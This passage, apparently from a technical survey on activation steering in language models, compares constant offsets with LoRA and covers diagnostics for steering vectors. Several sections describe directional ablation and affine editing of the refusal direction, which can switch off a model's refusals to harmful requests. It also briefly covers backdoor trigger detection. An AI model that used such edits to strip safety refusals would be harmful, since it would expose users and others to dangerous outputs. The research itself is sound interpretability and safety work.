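For conditional edits, the hypothesis becomes that a constant offset suffices when the model already computes the condition and has enough layers left to combine it with the offset. The earlier refusal example shows how this could work. The jailbreak had a refusal coordinate c of −3 and a harmfulness coordinate d of 4, while the harmless request had −1 and 0. If refusal depends on c alone, no offset can make the model refuse only the jailbreak. Suppose instead that refusal depends on a later neuron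 that outputs max(0, c + d − 2).

- Without an edit, the sum inside the neuron is −1 for the jailbreak and −3 for the harmless request, so the neuron outputs zero for both.
- With an offset that adds 2 to c, the sums become 1 and −1, so the neuron is active only for the jailbreak.

The offset brings every input closer to the neuron's threshold, and the model's measurement of harmfulness determines which inputs cross it. If d were the same for both requests, or if no later neuron combined it with c, the offset would affect both requests as before.

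The hypothesis fits Cai and colleagues' poor results near the output. Gröger and colleagues tested part of it more directly, using lists of made-up words and six rules that each assigned a list one of three answers. Before training any offset, they checked whether a linear probe could read the answer from the unedited model's hidden states. For three rules, based on the first letter or the number of words, the probe scored between 0.77 and 1.00 and the trained offset between 0.70 and 1.00. For the other three, based on the number of letters, the number of vowels or random labels, both scored near chance (0.33). Across four models, no offset learned a rule whose answers the probe couldn't read.

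On the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA scored higher than the offset on both models with reported results, at 0.55 and 0.52 compared with 0.37 and 0.36. The LoRA scores are still poor, but they are above chance for a quantity that the probe couldn't detect.

Probe and offset results have a correlation of 0.98, but the 24 cases fall into two clusters, one near chance and one near the maximum. None is a case where the model represents the answer but later layers can't use it. A probe can also miss information if it is applied at the wrong token. The first letter was perfectly readable at the first token of the input and unreadable at the last, so a probe at the last token alone would have wrongly predicted that the offset would fail.

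The backdoor result is also limited as evidence for safety uses because it held only for prompts like those in training. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the model would report having a backdoor, the vector scored below the unedited model. LoRA failed that test too, so the failure isn't evidence against constant offsets in particular. But real jailbreaks vary far more than a trigger does, and a model that reliably detects a trigger may not detect that a disguised request is harmful.

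The available evidence on swaps concerns extracted vectors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a vector extracted from several solved examples acts like a single example that blends them. In their simplified model, one example with input x and answer y gives the prediction y(x·q) for a new input q, which is always a multiple of y. Suppose the task is to turn a into b and b into a, where a and b are perpendicular and of length 1. An equal blend has x = a + b and y = b + a, so it gives the same prediction, a + b, for both inputs. Dong, Jiang and colleagues confirmed that extracted vectors fail on such two-way tasks in real language models. Their argument doesn't rule out a trained offset that performs swaps, because a trained offset isn't a blend of examples.

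### When the model lacks the ability

A constant offset can fail even when every input needs the same behavior. Gröger and colleagues showed this with OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during training. They tried to make each copy answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai, and counted the writing systems that appeared in most test answers.

After 9 billion tokens of training, a LoRA could produce 40 to 42 of the 42 writing systems, but a trained offset could produce only 7 or 8. Neither the LoRA's shared component nor its input-specific component produced any by itself. After 105 billion tokens, the trained offset produced 38 to 41, and the LoRA's shared component alone produced 37 to 40.

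Their explanation is that the early model had not yet formed the ability, so the LoRA had to supply some of the computation, while the later model needed only a constant offset to bring it out. The argument is partly circular, because the main evidence that the ability is missing is that a constant offset fails to bring it out. They checked whether training had missed a good offset by starting it from the average change made by examples in the prompt. This gave at most two writing systems, which makes a missed offset less likely. In Pythia-12B, a model from another laboratory, the LoRA again succeeded long before the offset did.

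A constant offset can fail even on "Answer in Thai", which involves no condition, so a failed offset doesn't prove that a behavior is conditional. The model may instead lack the ability, though this is unlikely for a finished model and a common language, and more plausible for a small model or a rare skill.

Lookup tables are different because an offset can store a limited number of new entries. A trained offset held about 200 entries, but only 115 when the table had 500. Even a rank-1 LoRA could answer 95% of a 500-entry table. The LoRA's shared component alone kept 76% of the LoRA's gain with 100 entries, but only 14% with 500. An operator could therefore try an offset for a few dozen warning codes, but would need a LoRA for several hundred.

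The stored entries don't generalize. An offset trained on 8 of 26 letters gave the right word for 28% of test inputs that began with one of those letters and for almost none of the others. By contrast, an offset trained on 8 examples of a trait kept 59% of the gain from training on 80, when tested on new instructions. Testing on new inputs therefore helps distinguish a behavior the model already had from one the offset memorized.

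### The procedure

1. Collect prompts where the behavior should change and prompts where it should stay the same, with the wanted answer for each. For a style or a persona, the model can write these answers itself under a system prompt. For prompts that should stay the same, use the unedited model's answers. Reserve some of both groups for testing, and include topics and wordings that don't occur in training.

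2. Freeze the model and train one vector per layer, adding it at every token to the hidden state at the end of the layer. Adila and colleagues explain why this is a good place. In the model they measured, the MLP's output made up only 40% to 70% of the layer's output by size, so an edit to the MLP's output misses much of what a layer passes on. (Their own edits there come close to full fine-tuning, but they can depend on the hidden state, so their success isn't evidence for constants.) Gröger and colleagues used 80 examples and 250 training steps for most behaviors. Search widely for the learning rate, since their best values for different models and tasks ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01.

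3. Train a LoRA on the same examples, with its own search for a learning rate. Compare the two on the text they generate for the reserved prompts. Training loss can mislead. In one of Gröger and colleagues' runs the LoRA's loss fell almost to zero and the offset's stayed much higher, but their scores on generated answers differed by only 0.03. Score the two groups of prompts separately, because an offset that makes the model refuse everything looks perfect on the harmful half.

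4. If the LoRA is clearly better, split its change. Estimate μ at the last token of prompts that were not in the training set, then run the LoRA with only BAμ and again with BAμ removed.

If the offset works as well as the LoRA on both groups of prompts, there is no gap between them for a gate or a learned map to close. If neither the offset nor the LoRA works, the problem is probably the examples, the training or the model's ability, and a more flexible edit may not help.

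If the offset does worse than the LoRA but the LoRA's shared component does well by itself, the first thing to check is the offset's training. More data may help. Gröger and colleagues' offsets learned to count words modulo three from 10,000 lists, but in another experiment, probably with far fewer examples, they never did better than always giving the most common answer. The location of the edit can also matter, because BAμ acts inside the layer, which gives it a little more freedom than an offset in the residual stream.

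If both constants fail and the full LoRA works, the next step is to fit a linear probe for the condition on the unedited model, at several layers and token positions. If the probe detects the condition, a gate or a low-rank edit can use it directly. If it doesn't, a linear gate on the same hidden states will fail too, and the edit has to compute the condition itself or get it from a separate classifier.

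## Signs that one direction does not fit every input

When a steered model does the right thing on some prompts and fails on others, the behavior may need a different change on each input. The vector may also have been computed from too few examples or added at the wrong layer, or the model may not represent the concept at all. Each cause has its own remedy. An edit that depends on the hidden state can't repair a badly computed or misplaced vector, and is called for only when the required direction varies between inputs.

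Most checks that distinguish the causes use contrast data, the pairs of examples from which people extract steering vectors. These checks take far less work than building a gate or a learned map.

### Directional agreement

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each contrast pair's difference vector and the extracted vector, which is the mean of those difference vectors.

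Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 3), (4, −3) and (−5, 0). Each has length 5, but they nearly cancel, so their mean is only (1, 0). Their cosines with the mean are 0.8, 0.8 and −1, which average to an agreement of only 0.2. Scaling the mean up to length 5 gives the offset (5, 0), which moves the first two examples in roughly the right direction and the third in the opposite of the right direction. Increasing the strength moves the third example even further from where it should go.

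If these three differences were also the changes the edit had to make, an offset could remove 1²/5², or 4%, of the squared error, by the formula in the section on the best constant. When the differences have equal length, this share is the square of the agreement, so with an agreement of 0.9 an offset could remove 81%.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering works better when the activation differences from individual training pairs agree in direction. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with CAA at layer 13, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each dataset, they extracted a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that shows the behavior relative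 to the other answer. In datasets with higher agreement, steering had a larger average effect and pushed the wrong way on fewer questions. In the six datasets that steered worst, many of the pairs' activation differences were close to perpendicular to their mean.

A second measure, the discriminability index d′, also predicted success. It is the distance between the means of the two groups of hidden states along the extracted vector, divided by the typical spread within a group. If the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

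The longer version of this study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found statistically significant rank correlations between both measures and three outcomes: the size of the effect, the share of questions pushed the wrong way, and how steeply the effect grew with strength. It also reports the length of each difference divided by the length of the mean, a ratio that was near 1 for the datasets that steered well. The length of the mean divided by the average length of the differences equals the average cosine with longer differences counted more, so this result doesn't independently confirm the cosine result. In the example, that quotient is 1/5, which matches the average cosine of 0.2.

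All of this evidence comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. A more basic problem is that noise can cause low agreement even when one direction suits every input. Suppose every difference contains the same useful component of length 1 plus a random component of length 3, perpendicular to it. Each difference then has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the useful direction. Averaging 250 differences shrinks the random part to about 0.19, so the mean has a cosine of 0.98 with the useful direction.

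### Noise or real variation

One way to check whether a vector is noisy is to split the pairs at random into two halves, extract a vector from each and compare them. If the two differ, more pairs should help. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a similar check, comparing vectors from small subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs. On most datasets the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, though the subsets were part of the 500, which raises the cosines a little. Vectors for the more steerable behaviors stabilized with fewer pairs. With 5 to 30 pairs, Braun and colleagues found so much variation between samples that they couldn't compare different ways of writing the prompts.

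A steering vector can be stable and still be a poor compromise between inputs. For example, a dataset with a thousand copies of each of the three differences above would very reliably give (1, 0).

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found a way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. (Their "rank-1 steering" is a constant offset in the terms used here.) For each of 20 concepts they wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and combined each pair with the same 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer. They then computed two averages:

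- γ, the average cosine between differences that come from the same question but different instructions;
- A, the average cosine between all differences, more than 99% of which compare different questions.

Low γ means that different instructions give different directions even for a single question, which is a fault in the contrast data. If γ is high and A is low, the instructions give similar directions for each question, but the shared direction changes from one question to the next. The ratio γ/A, which Robertson and colleagues call granularity, measures this change. For example, two concepts can both have A = 0.3. If the first has γ = 0.3, its granularity is 1 and changing the question adds no variation. If the second has γ = 0.9, its granularity is 3 and most of the variation comes from changing the question.

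Concepts with higher granularity reached lower steering scores, even after a search over layers and strengths (r = −0.46), and needed more trials to approach their best score (r = 0.44). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in steering scores, so high granularity suggests that one direction may not fit every input but doesn't establish it. The search tried only one extracted vector per layer, and a trained offset, which often beats an extracted one, might do better on the same concept. Natural differences can also change direction between questions because the topic changes, even when the edit could use the same direction throughout.

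Robertson and colleagues also tried repairs for faulty contrast data. These included scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a few long ones don't dominate, and grouping the instruction pairs when they fall into distinct clusters. The gains came mostly on concepts with low granularity, as one would expect if the repairs remove noise but don't keep the direction from changing across inputs.

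The size of the gap between positive and negative examples is a less useful measure. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, formatting habits, deception and impressions of famous scientists. Across these behaviors, the size of the gap had almost no correlation with how strongly the steered model showed the behavior (r = −0.045). They describe the gap as a difference in activations in some places and in trait scores in others, so it is unclear which one they tested. Either way, they measured the gap's size and not its direction, so their result doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues.

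The gap also shrank with more examples, while steering improved. Noise explains this, since averaging removes random components that make a vector longer without making it more useful. A long vector from a handful of examples may therefore be mostly noise.

### The wrong layer or strength

Many comparisons of behaviors use the same layer for every behavior. Bas and Novak used layer 15, and Braun and colleagues used layer 13. A behavior that scores badly in such a comparison may only need a different layer.

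Robertson and colleagues computed agreement, A, at the last token of the prompt for every layer and searched only the 15 layers where it was highest. On average over three models, this cut the number of layer-and-strength combinations needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best score hardly changed. Restricting the search noticeably hurt results for 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. Most of these failures occurred where the agreement pattern at the end of the prompt didn't resemble the pattern in the response, so comparing the two patterns first shows when to search more layers.

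The strength of steering matters as much as its direction. In Bas and Novak's experiments, as strength increased, the expression of a trait typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength, then fell, while coherence declined throughout.

A vector that works only at very high strength needs a different check. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two models on word tasks with function vectors, which are built from the average outputs of a few attention heads on solved examples. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the change a correct prompt normally makes to the hidden state at the same layer. When the researchers shortened these vectors to the normal length, the effect almost disappeared.

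They then replaced each vector with others of the same length. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the intended vector clearly helped. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector built for a different task worked slightly better than the intended one, and a random direction had about a third of its effect. Without such controls, someone could mistake the effect of adding a large vector for evidence that its direction is meaningful.

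### Whether the model represents the concept

Prompting is the simplest test of whether a model has a concept. If a model shows a behavior when prompted, it must represent that behavior somehow, so if a steering vector fails to produce it, that suggests a problem with the vector.

Steering did slightly better than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviors such as deception (71.3 against 69.4) in Bas and Novak's main result. It did much worse on personas such as pirates and vegans (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak infer that steering can amplify tendencies but is poor at adding knowledge. However, a model that averages 89.1 across public figures when prompted must already have much of that knowledge. A poor vector or an unsuitable layer is at least as likely to explain the gap, especially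 since Gröger and colleagues produced a pirate persona with trained offsets where extracted vectors failed.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a finer test that measures the concept's presence layer by layer. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, as if that layer were the last. The measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token at that layer is the right answer. Computing it requires no training and only one pass through the model per prompt.

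Billa compared A_lin with steering success on 24 simple concepts with two possible answers each, in five models. The highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest gain in the probability of the target answer. Billa suggests that extracted vectors will have negligible effects if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, and will probably work if it exceeds 0.1 at any layer. The layer with the highest A_lin is the first place to try steering. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to change the answer from London to Paris worked at layer 22, where A_lin was 0.20, but had no effect at layer 13, where A_lin was zero.

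Probe accuracy did not predict where steering would work. Billa's probes classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but adding the extracted vector at early layers had no effect. Billa's explanation is that the output stage is roughly linear, so the output scores for h + v, the hidden state plus the steering vector, are close to the scores for h plus the scores for v. Steering toward "Paris" therefore works if v, passed through the output matrix on its own, gives "Paris" a high score, and a direction can separate two groups perfectly without doing so.

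Concepts with an A_lin near zero inflate the correlations because they also have almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three. On a set of concepts with more varied prompts and numbers of answers, it was 0.18 and not significant. Refusal and personas differ from each other far more than Billa's 24 concepts do, and neither can be reduced to a single token, so A_lin is a weak basis for ranking them.

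Billa also trained a small neural network to recover the answer from each layer. Where the network succeeds but A_lin is low, the layer contains the information, but not in a form the output matrix can decode. Billa suggests nonlinear methods for those cases and holds that no steering method can work where A_lin is low and the network also fails. Both conclusions are too strong for trained offsets. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, A_lin was zero for all five of Billa's main groups of tasks, and extracted vectors failed there. But Yang and colleagues' trained vectors worked well at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks that included naming capitals. A trained offset can act through later layers, so it doesn't have to resemble the answer at the layer where it is added.

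### When the same vector helps and hurts

The most direct sign that one direction does not fit every input is a vector that shifts the model's behavior the wrong way on some inputs. Researchers call these inputs anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues found that about a third of their test questions were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the contrast prompts, adding instructions or solved examples. Some of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to each other, but no version was clearly better, and the anti-steerable share stayed between 29% and 43%.

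When a steering vector increases a behavior on about half the questions and decreases it on the rest, the inputs may need opposite changes, or the vector may have nothing to do with the behavior. If the inputs need opposite changes, there should be large effects in both directions, whereas an irrelevant vector mostly produces small ones. Plotting the size of the effect on each question before counting signs helps distinguish the two cases.

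If the large effects do go both ways, the next step is to look for something that the reversed inputs share. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found one such factor, the model's preference before steering. They measure it as answer mass, the total probability of all the continuations that give a particular answer. They built vectors for Gemma-3-4B by subtracting hidden states for wrong answers from hidden states for correct ones, then added them on BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. The same vector gave the larger gain to whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong.

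This is partly because Yu and colleagues extracted these vectors only from questions on which the model already preferred the correct answer, so the contrast data did not distinguish correct answers from preferred ones. Probes can have the same problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained only to rank wrong answers by their probability mass chose the correct answer to 78% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, because the model tends to prefer correct answers.

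Better data may not be enough. Yu and colleagues extracted one vector from questions where the model preferred the correct answer and another from questions where it preferred the wrong one. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection. Such projections can exaggerate a contrast, but if the opposition holds in the full space, mixing the two kinds of question would make the differences cancel, as in the three-vector example. A gate could detect which answer the model prefers, but raising the correct answer would also require information about whether that preference is right.

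Steering can also favor an answer's label instead of its meaning. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the assignment. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B followed the assignment on 93% of pairs. Their average results imply that steering moved Qwen's preference toward the second label under both assignments, by 1.41 when the first label was correct and by 0.78 when the second was. The vector therefore hurt when the first label was correct and helped when the second was, whereas a vector that promoted the correct answer would have switched labels with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, too, the part of the effect that followed the correct answer was slightly negative.

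These were word tasks, but multiple-choice tests of refusal or honesty could have the same flaw. Swapping the option letters in the test questions would reveal it. A gate would only hide the flaw, so the fix is to balance the letters in the contrast data or stop using letters.

Adding a vector can even have the opposite of the intended effect on average. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, extracted vectors from the outputs of single attention heads in three models. Some vectors detected a concept well but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a positive example above a negative one 97% of the time, yet the model showed steadily less wealth-seeking as the vector's strength increased. The study selected three inverted vectors for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, so it shows that such vectors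 exist but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that vectors added to the residual stream behave this way.

Torop and colleagues could often spot an inverted vector without generating any text. They added the vector while the model read a question, and flagged it as probably inverted if later heads that detect the same concept registered less of that concept. This test classified 82% of 90 selected vectors correctly. In 27 of 30 experiments, flipping the signs of the flagged vectors improved a standard method that steers many heads at once. The corrected edit is still the same for every input, so testing both signs should come before trying to make an edit depend on the input.

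### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or confounded vector | Two halves of the data give different vectors, instructions disagree on the same question, or the effect follows an option letter. | Collect more and better-balanced pairs, or train the offset. |
| Wrong layer, strength or sign | The vector works at another setting, or with its sign flipped. | Search over layers, strengths and both signs. |
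| Concept the model doesn't represent | Prompting fails too, and probes find nothing at any layer. | Fine-tune, or use another model. |
| Required direction that varies | The vector is stable, but large effects go both ways and a trained offset fails as well. | Use a state-dependent edit. |

The signs in the last row are not conclusive, because an offset can also fail when it is poorly trained. A stricter test is to sort the inputs into the suspected groups, then train one offset on each group and another on all the inputs. If each group's offset works on new inputs from its own group but makes results worse on the other group, and the joint offset fails, that is good evidence that the groups need different directions.

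In the three-vector example, the first two differences form one group with mean (4, 0), and the third forms another with mean (−5, 0). Using the right mean for each group would remove 76% of the squared error, compared with 4% for a single constant. The two means lie on the same line through the origin, so the edit needs only one direction and a gate that chooses its sign. Methods that choose a new direction for every input would be worth trying only if the remaining errors within each group matter.

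## Holding a behavior at a chosen level

Some edits have to bring every input to the same level of a behavior, as when an operator wants a model to refuse every request during an incident. To set the concept coordinate u·h to a level t, the edit is

h' = h + (t − u·h)u

The added vector depends on the hidden state so that the edited state h' satisfies u·h' = t for every input. The edit needs hardly more stored numbers than a constant offset, but the difficult part is choosing t.

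### Why removing a direction isn't enough

Directional ablation, the usual way to switch off a behavior such as refusal, sets t to zero by subtracting (u·h)u from the hidden state. This assumes that a coordinate of zero means the behavior is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* rejects this because most behaviors are typically present to some degree and typical hidden states often lie far from the zero vector.

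In the two-number example, the class means were (4, 3) and (1, −1), and their coordinates along u = (0.6, 0.8) are 4.8 and −0.2. Zero is close to the coordinate of the mean without the behavior, so ablation would work well. If we add (30, 40) to every hidden state, the difference between the means is still (3, 4), so extraction gives the same direction, but the coordinates become 54.8 and 49.8. Ablation still sets both to 0, which is about ten times as far from either class as the classes are from each other. The resulting hidden states may be unlike any that later layers have received.

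Real hidden states share a large common part, at least near the output. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) studies ablation after the last layer, where the exact effect is to add a fixed pattern, multiplied by the cosine between h and u, to the scores of all possible next tokens. If the refusal direction overlaps the common part, this cosine is far from zero even for harmless prompts, so the edit disturbs ordinary answers. On Gemma-2-9B, ablation made half of the outputs collapse into repetition. On Llama-3.2-3B, 86% of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal after ablation.

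### Restoring a reference point

Affine concept editing (ACE), the method that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes, replaces the arbitrary zero with a measured reference. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average hidden states for examples with and without the behavior, and let proj(x) be the part of x that lies along r, the direction between them. ACE removes the hidden state's own component along r, puts back the component of the average r⁻, and then adds a chosen multiple of r:

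h' = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

The length of r is set so that the edited states have the same average position along r as the examples without the behavior at α = 0, and the same as the examples with it at α = 1. Subtracting the first condition from the second gives r = r⁺ − r⁻, the usual extracted vector at its full length. In the shifted example, ACE therefore sets every coordinate to 49.8 + 5α.

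The paper calls steering "standardized" if α alone determines how strongly the model shows the behavior, regardless of the prompt, with 1 producing the behavior and 0 producing its absence. CAA isn't standardized, because at α = 0 it changes nothing, and the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. Ablating the direction r and then adding αr isn't standardized either, because α = 0 sets the component along r to zero, which need not correspond to the absence of the behavior.

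### How closely ACE controls refusal

The researchers tested ACE on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. They extracted r at the last token of harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They edited one layer's output at every token, using a layer near the middle of the model that they chose by looking at the results. Editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense. They used Llama 3 70B to classify whether each reply was a refusal.

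For each value of α, they compared the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, which would be equal under perfect control. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were much closer with ACE than with CAA, but they were nearly equal only when α was about −0.5 or 1.5. Those values lie beyond the two class averages by half the distance between them. At values in between, refusal still depended on the prompt. ACE also came closer to uniform control than CAA on the other models, although on some of them no method fully controlled refusal.

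ACE gives every prompt the same coordinate along r at the edited layer, so the remaining differences must come from other directions. The paper suggests that the extracted vectors may be flawed, or that ablation may not erase all information about refusal. To check, the researchers tried LEACE, which makes the smallest squared change that prevents any linear classifier from telling two classes apart. In preliminary experiments, LEACE did not improve control, and in many cases it made control worse.

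There are reasons to expect that failure. Singh and colleagues restate a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than chance once the class means are equal, and removing the difference between the means already makes them equal. LEACE also makes them equal, and its main advantage is that it changes the hidden states less. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent when hidden states have mean zero and their dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance. Neither method removes nonlinear traces of the concept, which later layers could still use. The class means also came from only the last prompt token, while the edit applied to all tokens, and the classes may differ along other directions at other tokens.

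The correction to the reference point was most useful on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that produced nonsense under ablation but coherent text under ACE at α = 0. Some comparisons between published results are less clear, because *COSMIC* (2025) describes directional ablation as usually editing many layers and ACE as editing only one.

Dang and Ngo avoided this problem by making all their edits after the last layer. On eight models, they compared plain ablation with two corrections. One keeps the direction and measures the coordinate from the harmless average, as ACE does at α = 0. The other, Centered Ablation, removes the direction's component along the harmless average. With either correction, at most about 4% of outputs collapsed on any model.

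On the three models where the refusal direction overlapped most with the shared part of the hidden states, the ACE-style correction substantially rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more of the harmless answers than the other method did. Harmless prompts differ in how much of the shared part they contain, and correcting along a direction that overlaps it resets those differences too. ACE may behave differently when applied in the middle of a model, but comparing the refusal direction r with the average harmless state is an easy check before using it.

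These results also show that a refusal score can easily mislead. One standard safety classifier judged 1.7% of the collapsed outputs from Gemma-2-9B harmful, while another judged 98.3% harmful. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by at most 0.7 points under any of the edits, even though plain ablation on Gemma-2-2B rewrote 88% of harmless free-form answers. Tests of a level-setting edit should therefore count incoherent outputs separately and compare ordinary answers before and after the edit.

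### Uniform control and conditional behavior

ACE depends on the hidden state, but it makes the model's behavior depend less on the prompt, because it closes the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along r. This suits an operator who wants every request refused, but not one who wants only harmful requests refused, because the edit overwrites one of the measurements that separate the two kinds of prompt. At α = 1, for example, Llama 3 8B refused to give advice on changing careers.

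An edit can keep such distinctions if it acts only on some inputs, as gated edits and activation capping do.

Holding a coordinate at a fixed level also doesn't guarantee a fixed level of behavior. Refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer, whereas an emotional tone can run through all of it. When Dang and Ngo applied Centered Ablation to four emotions at three times the normal strength, it removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. Even refusal can return after the opening words. On Gemma-2-9B, the edit removed the opening refusal, but 116 of 240 continuations then steered away from the request. Both results come from edits made after the last layer, so no later computation could spread the change.

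### Matching the spread of good examples

Setting every input to one value removes all variation, even if the wanted examples vary. Friendly replies, for example, aren't all equally friendly, so an edit that imitates them should leave some variation. The two affine edits that Singh and colleagues derived keep different amounts of it.

Suppose a coordinate x has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 among the source examples, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 among the target examples. Any straight-line edit that brings the source mean to 3 has the form x' = wx + 3, where the slope w determines how much of the original variation remains. The edit moves each example by (w − 1)x + 3, so the average squared movement is 4(w − 1)² + 9.

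| Edit | Formula | −2, 0 and 2 become | An input already at 3 becomes | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the mean | x + 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Match mean and spread | x/2 + 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Set the level | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 13 |

If only the means have to agree, w = 1 moves the examples least, which gives the translation. Matching the spread as well requires w = 1/2, the target spread divided by the source spread. (A slope of −1/2 would also match it, but with an average squared movement of 18.) With many dimensions the slope becomes a matrix,

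W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the source and target classes, which record the spread in every direction and how the directions vary together. With Σ₁ = 4 and Σ₂ = 1, the formula gives 1/2 again. If both classes follow normal distributions, this is also the optimal transport map, meaning the one that turns the first distribution into the second with the least total squared movement.

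Two groups of hidden states can still differ after their means are matched, and matching their covariances as well can remove the difference. In Singh and colleagues' experiment on biographies, hidden states for men and women still formed clusters after the means were matched. Once the covariances were matched too, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors described someone of the same gender, which is what chance would give in that dataset.

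As the table shows, both maps push an input that is already at the target average well beyond it, so they still need a gate. Setting the level needs no gate, but it discards all the variation.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, made transport cheap by treating every number in the activation vector separately. For each one, their method, Linear-AcT, sorts the source and target values, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line T(x). They fit one layer at a time, with the edits to earlier layers already in place. A strength λ then interpolates between the original value and the mapped one:

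x' = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

In the example, λ = 1/2 gives 0.75x + 1.5, and λ = 1 gives the full map. A multiplier on a steering vector has no such natural endpoint. In tests that added seven concepts to text from Gemma 2 2B, Linear-AcT worked best at λ near 1, while a version that matched only the means worked best near 2.5.

Matching the spread hardly changed how much the edit reduced toxicity. On Gemma 2 2B, toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with the mean-only version and 0.56% with Linear-AcT. On Llama 3 8B, they fell from 5.80% to 1.38% and 1.35%, respectively. On questions about common misconceptions, Linear-AcT was ahead by less than one point on both models. Its clearest advantage was therefore that its strength setting needs less tuning. By default, the toxicity edits skip values outside the range of the source examples, so even the mean-only version isn't quite a constant offset.

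### Solving for the level at every token

ACE fixes the coordinate u·h, but the same coordinate makes up a smaller share of a longer hidden state, which matters because later layers normalize. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, fix the share instead. Their target, γ, is the cosine between the edited hidden state and u. For a hidden state of length |h| whose cosine is now c, the amount of u to add is

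a = |h| · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Suppose the steering direction is u = (1, 0) and the target is a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. The state (0, 5) needs 3.75u added, (3, 4) needs no change, and (4, 3) needs 1.75u subtracted, so no single steering strength could bring all three to the target.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared such edits with global strengths on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They adjusted each global strength until the average cosine matched the target. The cosines of individual tokens still varied widely around that average, while solving for each token reduced the spread to almost zero. The near-zero spread follows from the formula, so it shows tight control over the cosine at one layer, not over the model's behavior. The wide spread under a global strength is more informative because it shows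 that many tokens can be far from the target even when the average is correct.

The gain over fixing the coordinate probably depends on the model. At the last prompt token, the length of the hidden state typically varied by about 8% of its average in the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, but by 53% in Gemma-2-9B.

Precise control substantially raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, when the target is high. The table gives average results for an edit that reaches the target cosine and then restores the hidden state's original length. Perplexity is shown as a multiple of the unedited model's value.

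| Target cosine | Change in task score (points) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | 152 |

A target cosine of 0.3 gives most of the benefit. Raising it to 0.5 adds less than a point and makes perplexity almost five times as high, probably because the concept direction leaves too little of the hidden state for everything else the model needs for that token. At a cosine of 0.7, the concept direction takes up 49% of the hidden state's squared length, leaving 51% for the rest. Making the edited state 20% longer, without changing the cosine, lowered the perplexity ratio at 0.7 from 152 to 84 and had little effect on task scores. Adding a times u without restoring the length also tended to preserve fluency better at high targets. But a ratio of 84 still means badly damaged text, so lowering the target is a better fix than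 lengthening the vector.

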